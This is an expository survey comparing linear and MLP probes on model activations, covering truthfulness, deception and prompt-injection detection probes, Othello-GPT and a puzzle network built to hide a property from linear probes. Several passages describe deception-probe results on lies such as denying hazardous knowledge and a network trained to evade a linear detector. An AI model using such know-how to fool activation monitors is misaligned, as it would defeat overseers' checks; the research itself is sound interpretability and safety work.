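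The final direction is the sum of all the turns, ignoring full circles. An MLP could in principle add up separately stored turns itself, so its curve might have stayed flat where the linear probe's rises. It did not, which suggests that the middle layers make the direction easier for both probes to read. But Yang and colleagues do not report the MLP's scores or size, so readers cannot tell whether the peak moved or how much the curve flattened. The probes' agreement on the order of only two models is also weak evidence, because it would happen half the time by chance.

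### Probes for truthfulness

Many recent comparisons come from attempts to detect false answers. They usually report the AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, probed four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters for whether an answer to a medical exam question is correct. They had a language model rewrite 500 questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, in four styles, and trained the probes only on the textbook style. The linear probe was a logistic regression, and the MLP had one hidden layer of 128 units. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the four models.

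| Style | Linear | MLP | MLP's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.780 | 0.807 | 0.027 |
| Patient | 0.755 | 0.766 | 0.011 |
| Colloquial | 0.723 | 0.738 | 0.015 |
| Clinical note | 0.704 | 0.743 | 0.039 |

Clinical notes are the hardest style for the linear probe, which scores 0.019 lower on them than on colloquial text. Switching to the MLP raises the score on clinical notes by 0.024 more than the score on colloquial text, so colloquial text becomes the hardest style.

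This swap may have nothing to do with non-linearity, because which of the two styles scores higher also depends on which linear probe is used. Mishra and colleagues also tested a second linear probe, whose weights are the average activations for right answers minus those for wrong answers. Averaged over the four models at a fixed layer, logistic regression scored 0.699 on colloquial text and 0.673 on clinical notes, while the second probe scored 0.690 and 0.731. Mishra and colleagues suspect that the L2 penalty ties logistic regression too closely to the textbook style.

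In the table, the tests in the other three styles include rewritten versions of training questions. On new questions only, the MLP's average gain over the linear probe was 0.037. In 15 of the 16 combinations of model and style, the MLP's score fell within the range where the two probes' confidence intervals overlap, and Mishra and colleagues conclude that the MLP adds nothing meaningful. That conclusion is too strong because, as they note elsewhere, overlapping intervals do not show that two scores are equal. With 100 test questions, the intervals are often more than 0.1 wide. Since both probes were tested on the same questions, an interval for the difference between their scores would be more informative. Mishra and colleagues also compared the probes at the layer where the linear probe did best, so the comparison does not test whether an MLP would do better at another layer.

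*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) gives a possible reason why MLPs add so little on tasks like this. It compares logistic regression with a 256-unit MLP on nine combinations of model and dataset, and argues that hallucinated answers differ from faithful ones mainly in their average activations. If two groups have bell-shaped distributions that differ only in their averages, the best boundary between them is flat, so a non-linear probe can't improve on the best linear one.

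*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026) reports a larger reversal, in a study of English, Hindi and Hinglish, a mixture of the two. Singh trained logistic regressions and 64-unit MLPs to detect unfaithful answers from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. With Mistral-7B's activations from just before the answer, the linear probe scored higher on Hinglish (0.893) than on English (0.755), while the MLP scored lower on Hinglish (0.699) than on English (0.785).

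This reversal probably reflects a shortage of examples. Mistral answered fewer than 1% of the 2,242 Hinglish questions faithfully, which leaves at most 22 faithful answers. Each probe trained on about two thirds of them, and Singh attributes the MLP's low score to overfitting. The MLP made little difference in most other conditions. Singh also cites Aiersilan (2026), who compared probes on three models of similar size and found that MLPs rarely beat a linear probe by more than 0.01.

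### Deception probes tested on new kinds of lie

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) compared logistic regression with a quadratic probe, which adds products of pairs of activations to the weighted sum. These products make the probe non-linear without a hidden layer. For example, the score z₁ + z₂ − 2z₁z₂ solves the earlier two-neuron pattern because it is 1 when exactly one neuron is on and 0 otherwise.

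The probes were trained to detect lies told by Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and tested on four other kinds of lie, using layers 20% and 66% of the way through the network. The table gives the AUROC.

| Lie | Linear, 20% | Linear, 66% | Quadratic, 20% | Quadratic, 66% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be something it is not | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
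| Choosing wrong answers in harmful contexts | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

For each of three kinds of lie, the linear and quadratic probes do better at the same layer. For lies about the user's gender, the linear probe does better at the later layer and the quadratic probe at the earlier one. All four scores for gender are close to chance or below it, so this reversal is weak evidence about where the network represents the lie.

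An AUROC of 0.14 means that a probe usually rates the truth as more deceptive than the lie. The information was present, because linear probes trained on part of each test set scored between 0.75 and 1.00. Those probes read the activations after a follow-up question asking whether the last answer was deceptive. The main comparison therefore measures how well each probe generalizes to new kinds of lie, as well as what each layer contains. Two probes that agree on familiar data may still generalize differently.

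### The order of layers

Few of these studies report results for both probes at every layer, although the usual claim is about trends across layers. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) compared a logistic regression with a 256-unit MLP on small four-layer transformers and Mamba networks, which update a running state instead of using attention. The networks' tasks included tracking whether a string has contained an odd number of ones so far and how deeply its brackets are nested.

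At the layers where these properties become readable, the linear probe's accuracy was between 99.2% and 99.9%, and the MLP's was at most 0.75 points higher. That largest gain, from 99.21% to 99.96%, removed about 95% of the linear probe's errors. When accuracy is close to 100%, a difference that looks negligible can therefore mean that one probe makes far fewer errors.

The MLP probe's lead over the linear probe was larger where accuracy was not yet near 100%. At the first Mamba layer, the linear probe predicted nesting depth with about 83% accuracy, and the MLP did 6.05 points better. Jiang suggests that this layer stores depth partly in a non-linear form, which the next layers make linear. The linear probe reached nearly 100% at the second layer, so both probes are more accurate there than at the first, but the MLP improves less.

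Jiang also probed for the type of open bracket at the top of the stack, which is the one that has to close next. There were two types, and guessing would score 50%. The table gives accuracy in percent at the third layer.

| Network | Trained to predict | Linear | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | The bracket on top | 96.1 | 96.9 |
| Mamba | The bracket on top | 80.4 | 85.2 |
| Transformer | Nesting depth, in two classes | 56.0 | 52.5 |

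The MLP scores higher than the linear probe on the first two networks and lower on the third, but both probes rank the networks in the same order. Jiang's argument depends on the difference between networks trained on different targets. The gap between the two transformers is about 40 points, so the choice of probe was unlikely to change that difference. In the third network, the linear probe scores slightly higher at the last layer than at the third layer, while the MLP scores slightly lower, but both are too close to chance for this to matter.

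*When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) found that an MLP probe's advantage over a linear probe varied by layer in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The study probed CLIP's text representations for spatial relations, using logistic regression and an MLP with hidden layers of 256 and 128 units. On the study's own score, where higher is better, the MLP raised the last layer's result only from 0.066 to 0.086. It extracted more in the early layers, reaching 0.214 at layer 2, but its advantage was gone by layer 10. The study concludes that CLIP loses the spatial relation by the last layer, rather than keeping it in a form that linear probes can't read.

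The comparison with a baseline is less robust. The study also probed a bag of words, which records the words in a text but not their order. The bag of words scored 0.359 with the linear probe and 0.218 with the MLP. No layer of CLIP reaches 0.359 with either probe, but layer 2 scores 0.214 with the MLP, almost the same as the bag of words with that probe. The choice of probe therefore affects whether the early layers appear to carry much less spatial information than the bag of words.

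The clearest disagreement about layers comes from a time series model rather than a language model. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) probed PatchTST, a transformer that forecasts series of numbers such as electricity use. The paper compared linear probes with MLP probes of 128 hidden units on four datasets, using the same data splits, optimiser, learning rate and number of training steps for both.

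For three properties, including volatility, the MLP probe reached 91–99% accuracy at the embedding layer, and later components changed its accuracy by at most 1.4 points. The linear probes improved later, at the feed-forward layer.

This fits the earlier case of a layer that holds the information needed to compute a property but not the property itself. Volatility depends on the size of the ups and downs, not their direction, and a weighted sum of the values cannot measure it because ups and downs cancel. PatchTST's embedding layer computes weighted sums of the input, so it preserves the information needed to compute volatility without computing it. The feed-forward layer contains a non-linear step and can put volatility into a form that a linear probe can read. Both probes scored near the maximum at the embedding layer on a fourth property, whether the series is rising or falling, which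 a weighted sum can measure by subtracting early values from late ones.

This result contradicts the general claim that linear and non-linear probes show the same trend across layers. It does not show how often language models behave this way, though Jiang's first Mamba layer is a milder example. The probes are most likely to agree when the network already represents the property linearly at every layer compared, as seems to be true of inflection.

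### When the linear probe scores higher

An MLP probe with at least two ReLU hidden units per label can reproduce any linear probe's scores exactly, because ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s) = s for any score s. If an MLP of that size does worse than the linear probe, the cause is its training or overfitting, not a lack of information in the probed network.

*Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025) probed a robot-control model for how its surroundings change over time. It made 48 comparisons between linear and MLP probes using R², the share of the variation that a probe predicts correctly. The linear probe scored higher in 42 of them. At the 95% confidence level, it was significantly better in 13, the MLP was never significantly better, and the other 35 showed no significant difference. The paper treats this as some evidence that the model represents these changes linearly. The 35 comparisons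 without a significant difference are consistent with that, but the 13 where the linear probe was better suggest that the MLPs did not train as well as they could have. If so, they might also have missed non-linear information.

*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) tested probes for detecting when an AI agent has encountered malicious instructions in outside material. Across four layers, the linear probe had an average AUROC of 0.964 on held-out data, with a minimum of 0.948. The standard MLP reached 0.947 at its best layer. A residual MLP, which adds shortcut connections around its hidden layers, averaged 0.897 and ranged from 0.810 to 0.955.

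The study trained every probe with the same learning rate and batch size for ten passes through the data. Settings that suit a linear probe may work poorly for an MLP, so the comparison may not be fair. The wide range for the residual MLP could come from unstable training as easily as from differences between layers. These results are a good reason to use a linear probe as a detector under similar conditions, but they are weaker evidence about whether the information is linear.

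Some studies put more effort into tuning the linear probe than the non-linear one. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), which tested probes on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, used cross-validation to choose the linear probe's L2 penalty from four values. It describes only one setting for the MLP, with 256 hidden units and a dropout rate of 0.3, yet treats that probe as an upper bound. An MLP can serve as an upper bound only if it is trained to near its best possible performance.

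Poor tuning changes a trend only if it lowers the MLP's performance more in some conditions than in others. Overfitting is worst where examples are scarce, which is probably why Singh's reversal appeared in Hinglish. A more convincing comparison would tune each probe separately on validation data and train it from several random starts.

### Controls that agreement cannot replace

Li and Subramani ran control tasks for both kinds of probe, but most of the other comparisons use only accuracy or AUROC. Kim and Lee ran no control task, so their results cannot show how much of the MLP's 4.5-point gain in GPT-OSS-20B comes from the probe's capacity.

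Mishra and colleagues trained probes on shuffled labels and tested them on the real ones, which gave an average AUROC of 0.488. This makes it unlikely that a flaw in the test set produced their results. Unlike a control task, this test does not measure memorisation, because the probe is not scored on the random labels it learned. Jiang came closer to a control task by shuffling whole sequences of labels between inputs. Those probes did no better at any layer than a guess based on position.

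Two probes can also agree because they both rely on the same irrelevant cue. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) trained a linear probe to distinguish three kinds of reasoning, including deduction and induction. The probe reached 100% accuracy at layer 32 of a language model, and a test with shuffled labels confirmed that this was not chance. But the three kinds of task also differed in format, which explained all of the separation. The shuffled labels could not reveal this, because format did predict the correct label. An MLP could have used the same cue, so a perfect score from it would not have been further evidence that the probes detected the kind of reasoning. Researchers have to vary the format and the kind of reasoning independently to tell which one a probe detects.

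## When a linear probe fails and a non-linear one succeeds

In most of the recent comparisons, an MLP probe did little better than a linear one. These results are weak evidence about properties that a network encodes non-linearly. Researchers have found or built several networks where a linear probe does badly and a more flexible one does well.

### Exclusive-or with two neurons

The simplest case is exclusive-or, the earlier pattern in which exactly one of two neurons is on. A linear rule can get at most three of the four on-off combinations right. For example, if the neurons' activations are a and b, the rule "a + b is greater than 0.5" fails only when both neurons are on.

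If the four combinations are equally common, logistic regression does not find even that rule, because its cross-entropy is lowest when both neurons have a weight of zero. With all the weights and the constant at zero, every case gets a probability of 0.5 and the average loss is 0.69. A small increase in a's weight lowers the loss when only a is on and raises it by the same amount when both are on. The same holds for b and for the constant, and because the problem is convex, no other weights do better. With weights of 1 and a constant of −0.5, the probe gets three cases right, but its average loss is 0.78 because its loss on the fourth is so large.

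LCA would read the zero weights as a sign that neither neuron matters, although the property depends on both. A probe with two hidden units solves the task by computing ReLU(a + b) − 2 × ReLU(a + b − 1):

| a | b | ReLU(a + b) | ReLU(a + b − 1) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The gap between the probes also depends on the data. If both neurons are on for only 2% of words, the three-out-of-four rule is right 98% of the time and the MLP is only two points more accurate. A linear probe can also be right in every case if the layer has a third neuron, c, that is on exactly when both a and b are on, because a + b − 2c then gives the right answer.

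### Two explanations for the same gap

Suppose a network reads two yes-or-no answers from a witness, and an MLP probe can detect whether the answers differ but a linear probe can't. The network may encode the contradiction non-linearly, with its later layers comparing the two answers to detect it. Alternatively, the network may never compare the answers, and only the probe does.

The activations in this layer could be identical under both explanations, so no probe trained on them can distinguish the two, but an experiment on the rest of the network can. If the network detects contradictions, changing one answer should change whether it detects one, while changing both should not.

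### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known real case involves Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, they turn the trapped discs over, so a disc can change colour many times. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves, without showing it a board or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

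They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The MLP had one hidden layer. The table gives error rates in percent for the network trained on random games and for another trained on about 112,000 championship games.

| Layer | Random games, linear | Random games, MLP | Championship, linear | Championship, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9 | 11.3 | 24.2 | 12.8 |
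| 2 | 20.5 | 7.5 | 23.8 | 10.3 |
| 3 | 20.4 | 4.8 | 23.7 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 20.6 | 3.4 | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| 5 | 21.1 | 2.4 | 23.6 | 9.8 |
| 6 | 21.6 | 1.8 | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| 7 | 22.2 | 1.7 | 23.8 | 11.4 |
| 8 | 23.1 | 4.6 | 24.3 | 12.4 |

Most of the linear probe's success comes from empty squares, which made up about 53% of the total. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed each disc's colour at random would be wrong 23.5% of the time. The linear probe did only slightly better than that on the network trained on random games, so it had learned little about colour.

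The two probes also rank this network's layers differently. The linear probe does best at layer 3 and the MLP at layer 7, and their rank correlation across the eight layers is −0.31. In the championship network, the MLP leads by 11 to 14 points, but the rank correlation is 0.86. A large gap between the probes' scores therefore does not determine whether they rank the layers in the same order. But the linear scores for the championship network span only 0.7 points, so the linear probe's ranking there depends on very small differences.

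Li and colleagues had good reasons to think that the MLP was not working out the board entirely by itself. On an untrained network, the MLP's error was never below 25.4%, only one to three points better than the linear probe's. If the MLP could have worked out the board from any record of the moves, it should have done much better there.

They also tested whether the network used the information. They adjusted its activations until the MLP's output was a board with one square changed, then let the network finish its calculation. The predicted moves largely fitted the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the average number of wrong or missing moves was 0.12, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board appears to be essentially non-linear.

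### Mine and yours instead of black and white

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) probed the same network, trained on random games, but labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The table gives accuracy in percent, with layers numbered from 0. The linear scores for black and white are a few points lower than those in the earlier study.

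| Layer | Linear, black/white/empty | MLP, black/white/empty | Linear, mine/yours/empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| 2 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| 5 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| 6 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| 7 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

With the new labels, the linear probe beat the old MLP at every layer. The network had not changed, and neither had the form of the linear probe. The reason is that a disc's colour depends on two facts, whose disc it is and whose turn it is:

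| Disc | Black to move | White to move |
|---|---|---|
| Mine | Black | White |
| Yours | White | Black |

A disc is black when it is "mine" (it belongs to the player to move) and Black is to move, or when it is "yours" and White is to move. This is exclusive-or with the answers reversed, so a linear probe cannot compute colour from ownership and turn, even if it can decode each perfectly, but an MLP can. If researchers kept only the positions where Black is to move, "mine" and "black" would mean the same thing, and the linear probe would score equally well with either set of labels.

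The MLP probably computed the colours from two facts that the network stores linearly, which would explain the original gap. Colours add little to predicting legal moves, because the same rule applies to both players once the discs are labelled "mine" and "yours". Nanda and colleagues also found some attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's.

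They confirmed that the network uses the new labels by adding a single vector to its activations at each layer, in the direction that their linear probe associated with "mine", "yours" or "empty". Changing the owner of a disc this way left 0.10 errors per position, compared with 0.12 with the earlier method. Since the linear intervention also worked, the success of the earlier one shows that the network uses information about the board, but not that it stores the information non-linearly.

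Changing the labels also changed the linear probe's trend across layers. With the labels for black and white, the linear probe has a rank correlation of about 0.16 with the MLP. With the new labels, its correlation with the same MLP is 0.99. The disagreement between the two probes for black and white therefore came mostly from the labels, though a researcher who compared only those two probes would have blamed the linear probe.

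A linear probe can fail because the researcher chose labels for a different quantity from the one the network uses, and there is no general recipe for finding the right labels. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron encodes distance non-linearly, but it linearly encodes squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law.

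Later work has strengthened the evidence that networks trained on Othello represent the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' features to the board without supervision, and the different models learned very similar features. These results are stronger evidence that the models represent the board than evidence about the form of that representation.

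### A property hidden from linear probes

In Othello-GPT, better labels removed the gap between linear and non-linear probes, but a network built for a 2026 competition does use a non-linear encoding. For BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*, the organisers trained a small network to detect eight properties of short texts, such as whether a text mentions food or is phrased as a question. After one layer, the network represented seven of the properties linearly and one non-linearly. Entrants had to find the exception and explain how the network represented it.

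At the 64-neuron layer, one entrant's linear probe and an MLP probe both had AUROCs of at least 0.99 on seven of the eight properties. On the eighth, whether the text mentions a country, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.49, no better than guessing, while the MLP reached 0.99.

The network stores "food" and "country" largely along the same direction. A simplified version has four positions on a line:

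| Text mentions | Position | Position squared |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2 | 4 |
| A country | −1 | 1 |
| A country and food | 1 | 1 |
| Food | 2 | 4 |

Along the food direction, a cut-off at zero separates texts about food from the rest. Texts that mention a country lie in the middle, with other texts on both sides, so no single cut-off separates them. Squaring the position makes a single cut-off work, because the texts in the middle then have the smallest values. In the real network, the squared position predicted "country" with an AUROC of 0.98.

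This encoding makes the two kinds of probe show very different trends. Another entrant's linear probes detected countries with 99% accuracy one layer before the middle layer, 43% at the middle layer and 96% one layer after it. An MLP probe scored 96% at the middle layer, so it showed no such drop. The linear results alone show that the network kept the information, because the later layer could not have recovered the countries if the middle layer had lost them.

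The network also relies on the encoding. When an entrant moved the activations for texts without a country towards the centre, the network changed its answer to "country" 82% of the time. Moving the activations for texts with a country outwards reversed the answer 99% of the time. The other seven answers hardly changed.

The puzzle shows that a network can use a property that linear probes cannot detect. It isn't evidence that this happens often, because BlueDot built the network to have such a property and introduced the puzzle by noting that most networks represent features linearly. The result matters more to anyone using linear probes to check a network that someone may have trained to evade them. One entrant trained a similar network against a linear classifier for detecting countries, and got a linear AUROC of 0.52 and an MLP score of 0.97.

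### Codes that an ordinary MLP also misses

A network can also develop a non-linear encoding without anyone intending it. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to read up to nine random symbols, drawn from a set of 30, and then repeat them. The larger networks used a separate set of directions for each position in the sequence, as the researchers had expected. The smallest ones used the same directions for every position and marked the position by the size of the vector.

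Suppose a network has one neuron per symbol and stores each new symbol at 40% of the strength of the one before. The sequence Y, X, Z then gives activations of 1 for Y, 0.4 for X and 0.16 for Z. To repeat the sequence, the network outputs the strongest symbol, Y, and subtracts it. X is now the strongest, so the network outputs and subtracts X, which leaves Z. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time.

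A linear probe has trouble telling whether X is the second symbol. X has an activation of 1 if it comes first, 0.4 if it comes second and 0.16 if it comes third. Because 0.4 lies between the other two values, a single cut-off cannot separate it from both. The real networks are harder to probe, because the symbols overlap in a few dozen neurons and a probe has to remove the early symbols before it can identify the late ones.

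The table gives the percentage of sequences that each probe decoded correctly. The purpose-built probe peels off the symbols one by one.

| Neurons in the network | Linear | MLP | Purpose-built |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 2 | 92 |
| 64 | 1 | 4 | 97 |
| 128 | 31 | 55 | 100 |
| 256 | 89 | 98 | 100 |
| 512 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,024 | 99 | 100 | 100 |

The linear probe and the MLP rank the networks almost identically by how easy they are to decode. Both fail on the network with 64 neurons, with nearly the same results, even though that network repeats 97% of sequences correctly. A researcher who took the MLP as an upper bound would wrongly conclude that the network had not stored the sequence.

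The encoding depends on the network receiving each symbol it has just produced as its next input, which lets it subtract that symbol. When Csordás and colleagues trained networks of the same size without this feedback, the linear probe decoded 89% of sequences and the MLP 95%.

Csordás and colleagues caution that onion representations suit sequences that a network recalls in order, and that they found them only in small networks of one recurrent type. They suspect that large language models face similar pressure to save space, but did not test this.

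Other research has found that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The circle needs two dimensions, but a linear probe can still identify the day, because a straight line can separate any one of the seven points from the other six.

### When the map can be anything

In the Othello and BlueDot cases, interventions helped show what the network uses. But interventions can also mislead if the researcher allows a complicated enough translation between the network's activations and the hypothesis. In the experiments on sequences, changing symbols according to the onion account worked about 95% of the time even in the two largest networks, which have separate directions for each position. Two different accounts of the same network can therefore both pass an intervention test.

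*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines an extreme case of this problem in causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The researcher trains a reversible map that converts a layer's activations into new variables, and assigns some of these variables to a step of the algorithm. They then copy the values of those variables from a run on one input into a run on another, convert the result back into activations, and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. Most researchers allow only linear maps.

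Sutter and colleagues proved that without such a limit, any algorithm that solves the task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The proof's two main assumptions are that every layer keeps different inputs distinct, and that for every possible output, each layer has some activations that produce it. Under the first assumption, a sufficiently powerful map can recover the exact input from the activations. Under the second, the activations can be replaced with ones that produce whatever output the algorithm gives. The intervention can therefore succeed without revealing how the network works.

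Their experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that cannot do the task. In one task, a language model must complete sentences such as "Ana and Ben met, and Ben gave a key to", where the answer is "Ana". The proposed algorithm checks whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other name. With a non-linear map, this algorithm matched randomly initialised models perfectly. In a model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect match throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. A linear map gave a nearly perfect match only when training was complete.

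Non-linear maps can also erase a trend across layers. Sutter and colleagues trained a three-layer network to check whether two pairs of inputs are alike, meaning that the inputs match in both pairs or differ in both. With linear maps, they could manipulate the network's intermediate result for each pair in the early layers but much less well in the third. With non-linear maps, they could do so almost perfectly in all three layers, so there was no longer a difference between layers to suggest where the network keeps these results.

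Researchers had met the same problem in the debate over probe capacity, and this method was meant to avoid the weaknesses of probing. The linear map tracked what the language model had learned more closely than the non-linear maps did, which favors using one. However, Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify that preference formally, and linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself did on the task. They advise using linear maps when there is reason to believe that the network encodes the relevant features linearly, and otherwise examining the trade-off between a map's accuracy and its complexity.

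The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, so how well a map works on unfamiliar inputs can still be informative. The non-linear map did badly when the test sentences used different people's names from the training sentences, apparently because it had learned facts about particular names rather than a general way to find the algorithm's variable.

### What follows from a gap, or from no gap

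If an MLP probe outperforms a linear probe, the activations contain information that the linear probe misses, at least for the chosen labels and data. To conclude that the network encodes the property non-linearly, a researcher also needs to rule out a simpler set of labels that a linear probe could recover, and to show by intervening on the activations that the network's output depends on the proposed encoding. The intervention should be simple enough that it could fail if the proposed encoding were wrong. Moving activations towards or away from a centre is a better test in this respect than applying an eight-layer map.

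If both probes do well, the property is linearly readable, but the network may not have computed it for any purpose. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024) reports that linear probes can read the exclusive-or of two features in language models even when the model has no obvious reason to compute it. One explanation the post considers is that this is a side effect of other computations. As with the earlier neuron c, a network only has to detect when two features occur together to make their exclusive-or linearly readable. If both probes do badly, the information may still be there, as in the small recurrent networks.

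If the gap between the linear probe and the MLP is small at every layer, the earlier rule about margins implies that the two probes can order layers differently only where the linear scores are nearly equal. A small average gap does not guarantee this, because a large gap at a single layer could still change which layer ranks first. Where the gaps are large, researchers have to measure the MLP's order directly.

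## Whether agreement about trends extends to the roles of neurons

Two probes can rank every layer of a network in the same order while relying on different neurons within each layer. To get from "both kinds of probe show similar trends" to "the linear probe identifies the right neurons", a researcher has to assume four things:

1. Linear and non-linear probes rank layers, or networks, in the same order.
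2. Probes that rank layers in the same order rely on the same neurons within each layer.
3. The absolute weight of a neuron in a linear probe measures how much the probe relies on that neuron.
4. The neurons that a probe relies on are the ones that the network uses for the property.

There is fairly good evidence that linear and non-linear probes rank networks in the same order. *GENEB* (2026), a study of networks trained on DNA, compared logistic regression with a 256-unit MLP on 11 networks and 13 tasks. On telling coding from non-coding DNA, the two probes' rankings of the networks had a correlation of 0.982. There is also good evidence that the two kinds of probe are similarly accurate. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) found that linear probes and MLPs did about equally well on average over 247 grammatical tasks.

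Neither comparison covered which neurons the probes relied on. A probe's weights are an imperfect measure of this, because neurons differ in scale and are correlated with each other. The comparisons therefore leave open whether agreement about layers extends to neurons, and whether the network itself uses the neurons that a probe relies on.

### Equal scores from different neurons

Suppose each of three layers has three neurons, A, B and C, and a property holds for half of all words. Neuron A matches the property (on if it holds, off if it doesn't) for 70% of words in layer 1, 90% in layer 2 and 80% in layer 3. Neuron B is on for a random half of the words. Neuron C is set so that A is on if and only if exactly one of B and C is on. B and C together therefore carry the same information as A, but as an exclusive-or.

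The best linear probe uses only neuron A, but an MLP can use neurons B and C instead. Both probes then score 70%, 90% and 80% on the three layers. Shuffling one neuron's activations among the words shows that the probes use different neurons. The table gives accuracy in percent on layer 2.

| Neuron shuffled | Linear probe | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 90 |
| A | 50 | 90 |
| B | 90 | 50 |
| C | 90 | 50 |

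Neuron A comes first in the linear probe's ranking and last in the MLP's. A real MLP would probably use A at least partly, because A is easier to learn from. But the layer scores would be the same either way, so they cannot show which neurons the MLP uses, or whether the network's later layers use A or the other pair.

Even two linear probes can disagree like this if they have different penalties, as in the earlier case of duplicate neurons.

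### Memorisation with a linear probe

A linear probe can memorise more when it has more inputs. With two labels, it can fit every possible labelling of at most 769 word types on one BERT layer, compared with 9,985 on the 9,984 neurons that LCA uses. With 40 labels, LCA's probe has 399,360 weights, about half as many as a 1,000-unit MLP on a single layer.

Durrani and colleagues measured the effect with random-label control tasks. The table gives selectivity for part-of-speech tagging, in percentage points.

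| Network | All 9,984 neurons | Top 499 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 14.49 | 31.84 |
| XLNet | 23.53 | 31.98 |
| RoBERTa | 17.93 | 31.91 |

These figures imply that the BERT probe got 81.7% of the random labels right with all the neurons and 64.1% with the selected ones. Selecting neurons therefore removed a lot of the probe's capacity to memorise, while its accuracy on real labels fell by only 0.24 points.

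Durrani and colleagues take the higher selectivity as a sign that their method selects neurons well. But a probe with 499 inputs has less room to memorise than one with 9,984, whichever neurons it receives, and this could also explain the higher selectivity. The results from the three networks fit this explanation. Their selectivities differ by up to nine points with all the neurons, but by less than 0.2 points with 499. On semantic tagging, the selected neurons also give nearly the same selectivity in all three networks, between 26.8 and 27.2.

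Selectivity depends on more than the number of neurons. In Durrani and colleagues' 2020 study, a probe on 400 BERT neurons had a selectivity of 31.68 on part-of-speech tagging, while one on 368 ELMo neurons had a selectivity of 38.51. To find out what the ranking of neurons contributes, a researcher would have to compare the top neurons with the same number of random ones. The study reports the accuracy of a probe on 499 random BERT neurons, but not its selectivity.

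Even a large advantage over random neurons would not show that BERT uses the selected ones. Selectivity compares two probes trained on the same frozen activations, so it would be the same even if the rest of the network used none of the 499 neurons. The ablation test in these studies has the same limitation, because it sets neurons to zero only in the probe's input.

### Ranking neurons by performance

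A researcher can look for the neurons that predict the property best instead of ranking neurons by a probe's weights. A greedy search starts with the best single neuron, then repeatedly adds whichever neuron helps most. This is very slow with an ordinary probe, because choosing 50 of BERT's 768 neurons means training 768 + 767 + … + 719 = 37,175 probes.

Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, avoid the retraining by using a Gaussian probe. For each label, the probe estimates the average activation of every neuron, how much each neuron varies, and how the neurons vary together. It assumes that the activations for each label follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with these averages and variances. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a label v for a representation h:

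P(v | h) = P(v) × p(h | v) / Σ P(v′) × p(h | v′)

Here P(v) is the frequency of label v, p(h | v) is the density of that label's distribution at h, and the sum covers every label v′. If the activations of all the neurons follow such a distribution, so do the activations of any subset. A researcher can therefore score a subset by deleting the averages and variances of the other neurons, without retraining.

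Torroba Hennigen and colleagues suspected that choosing neurons by performance would be more robust than choosing them by weights, which depend on correlations, variance and penalties. They applied the performance method to 36 languages. On average, about 35 of the 768 neurons in multilingual BERT's last layer captured most of the information they could find about a grammatical property. For fastText word vectors, about 10 were enough.

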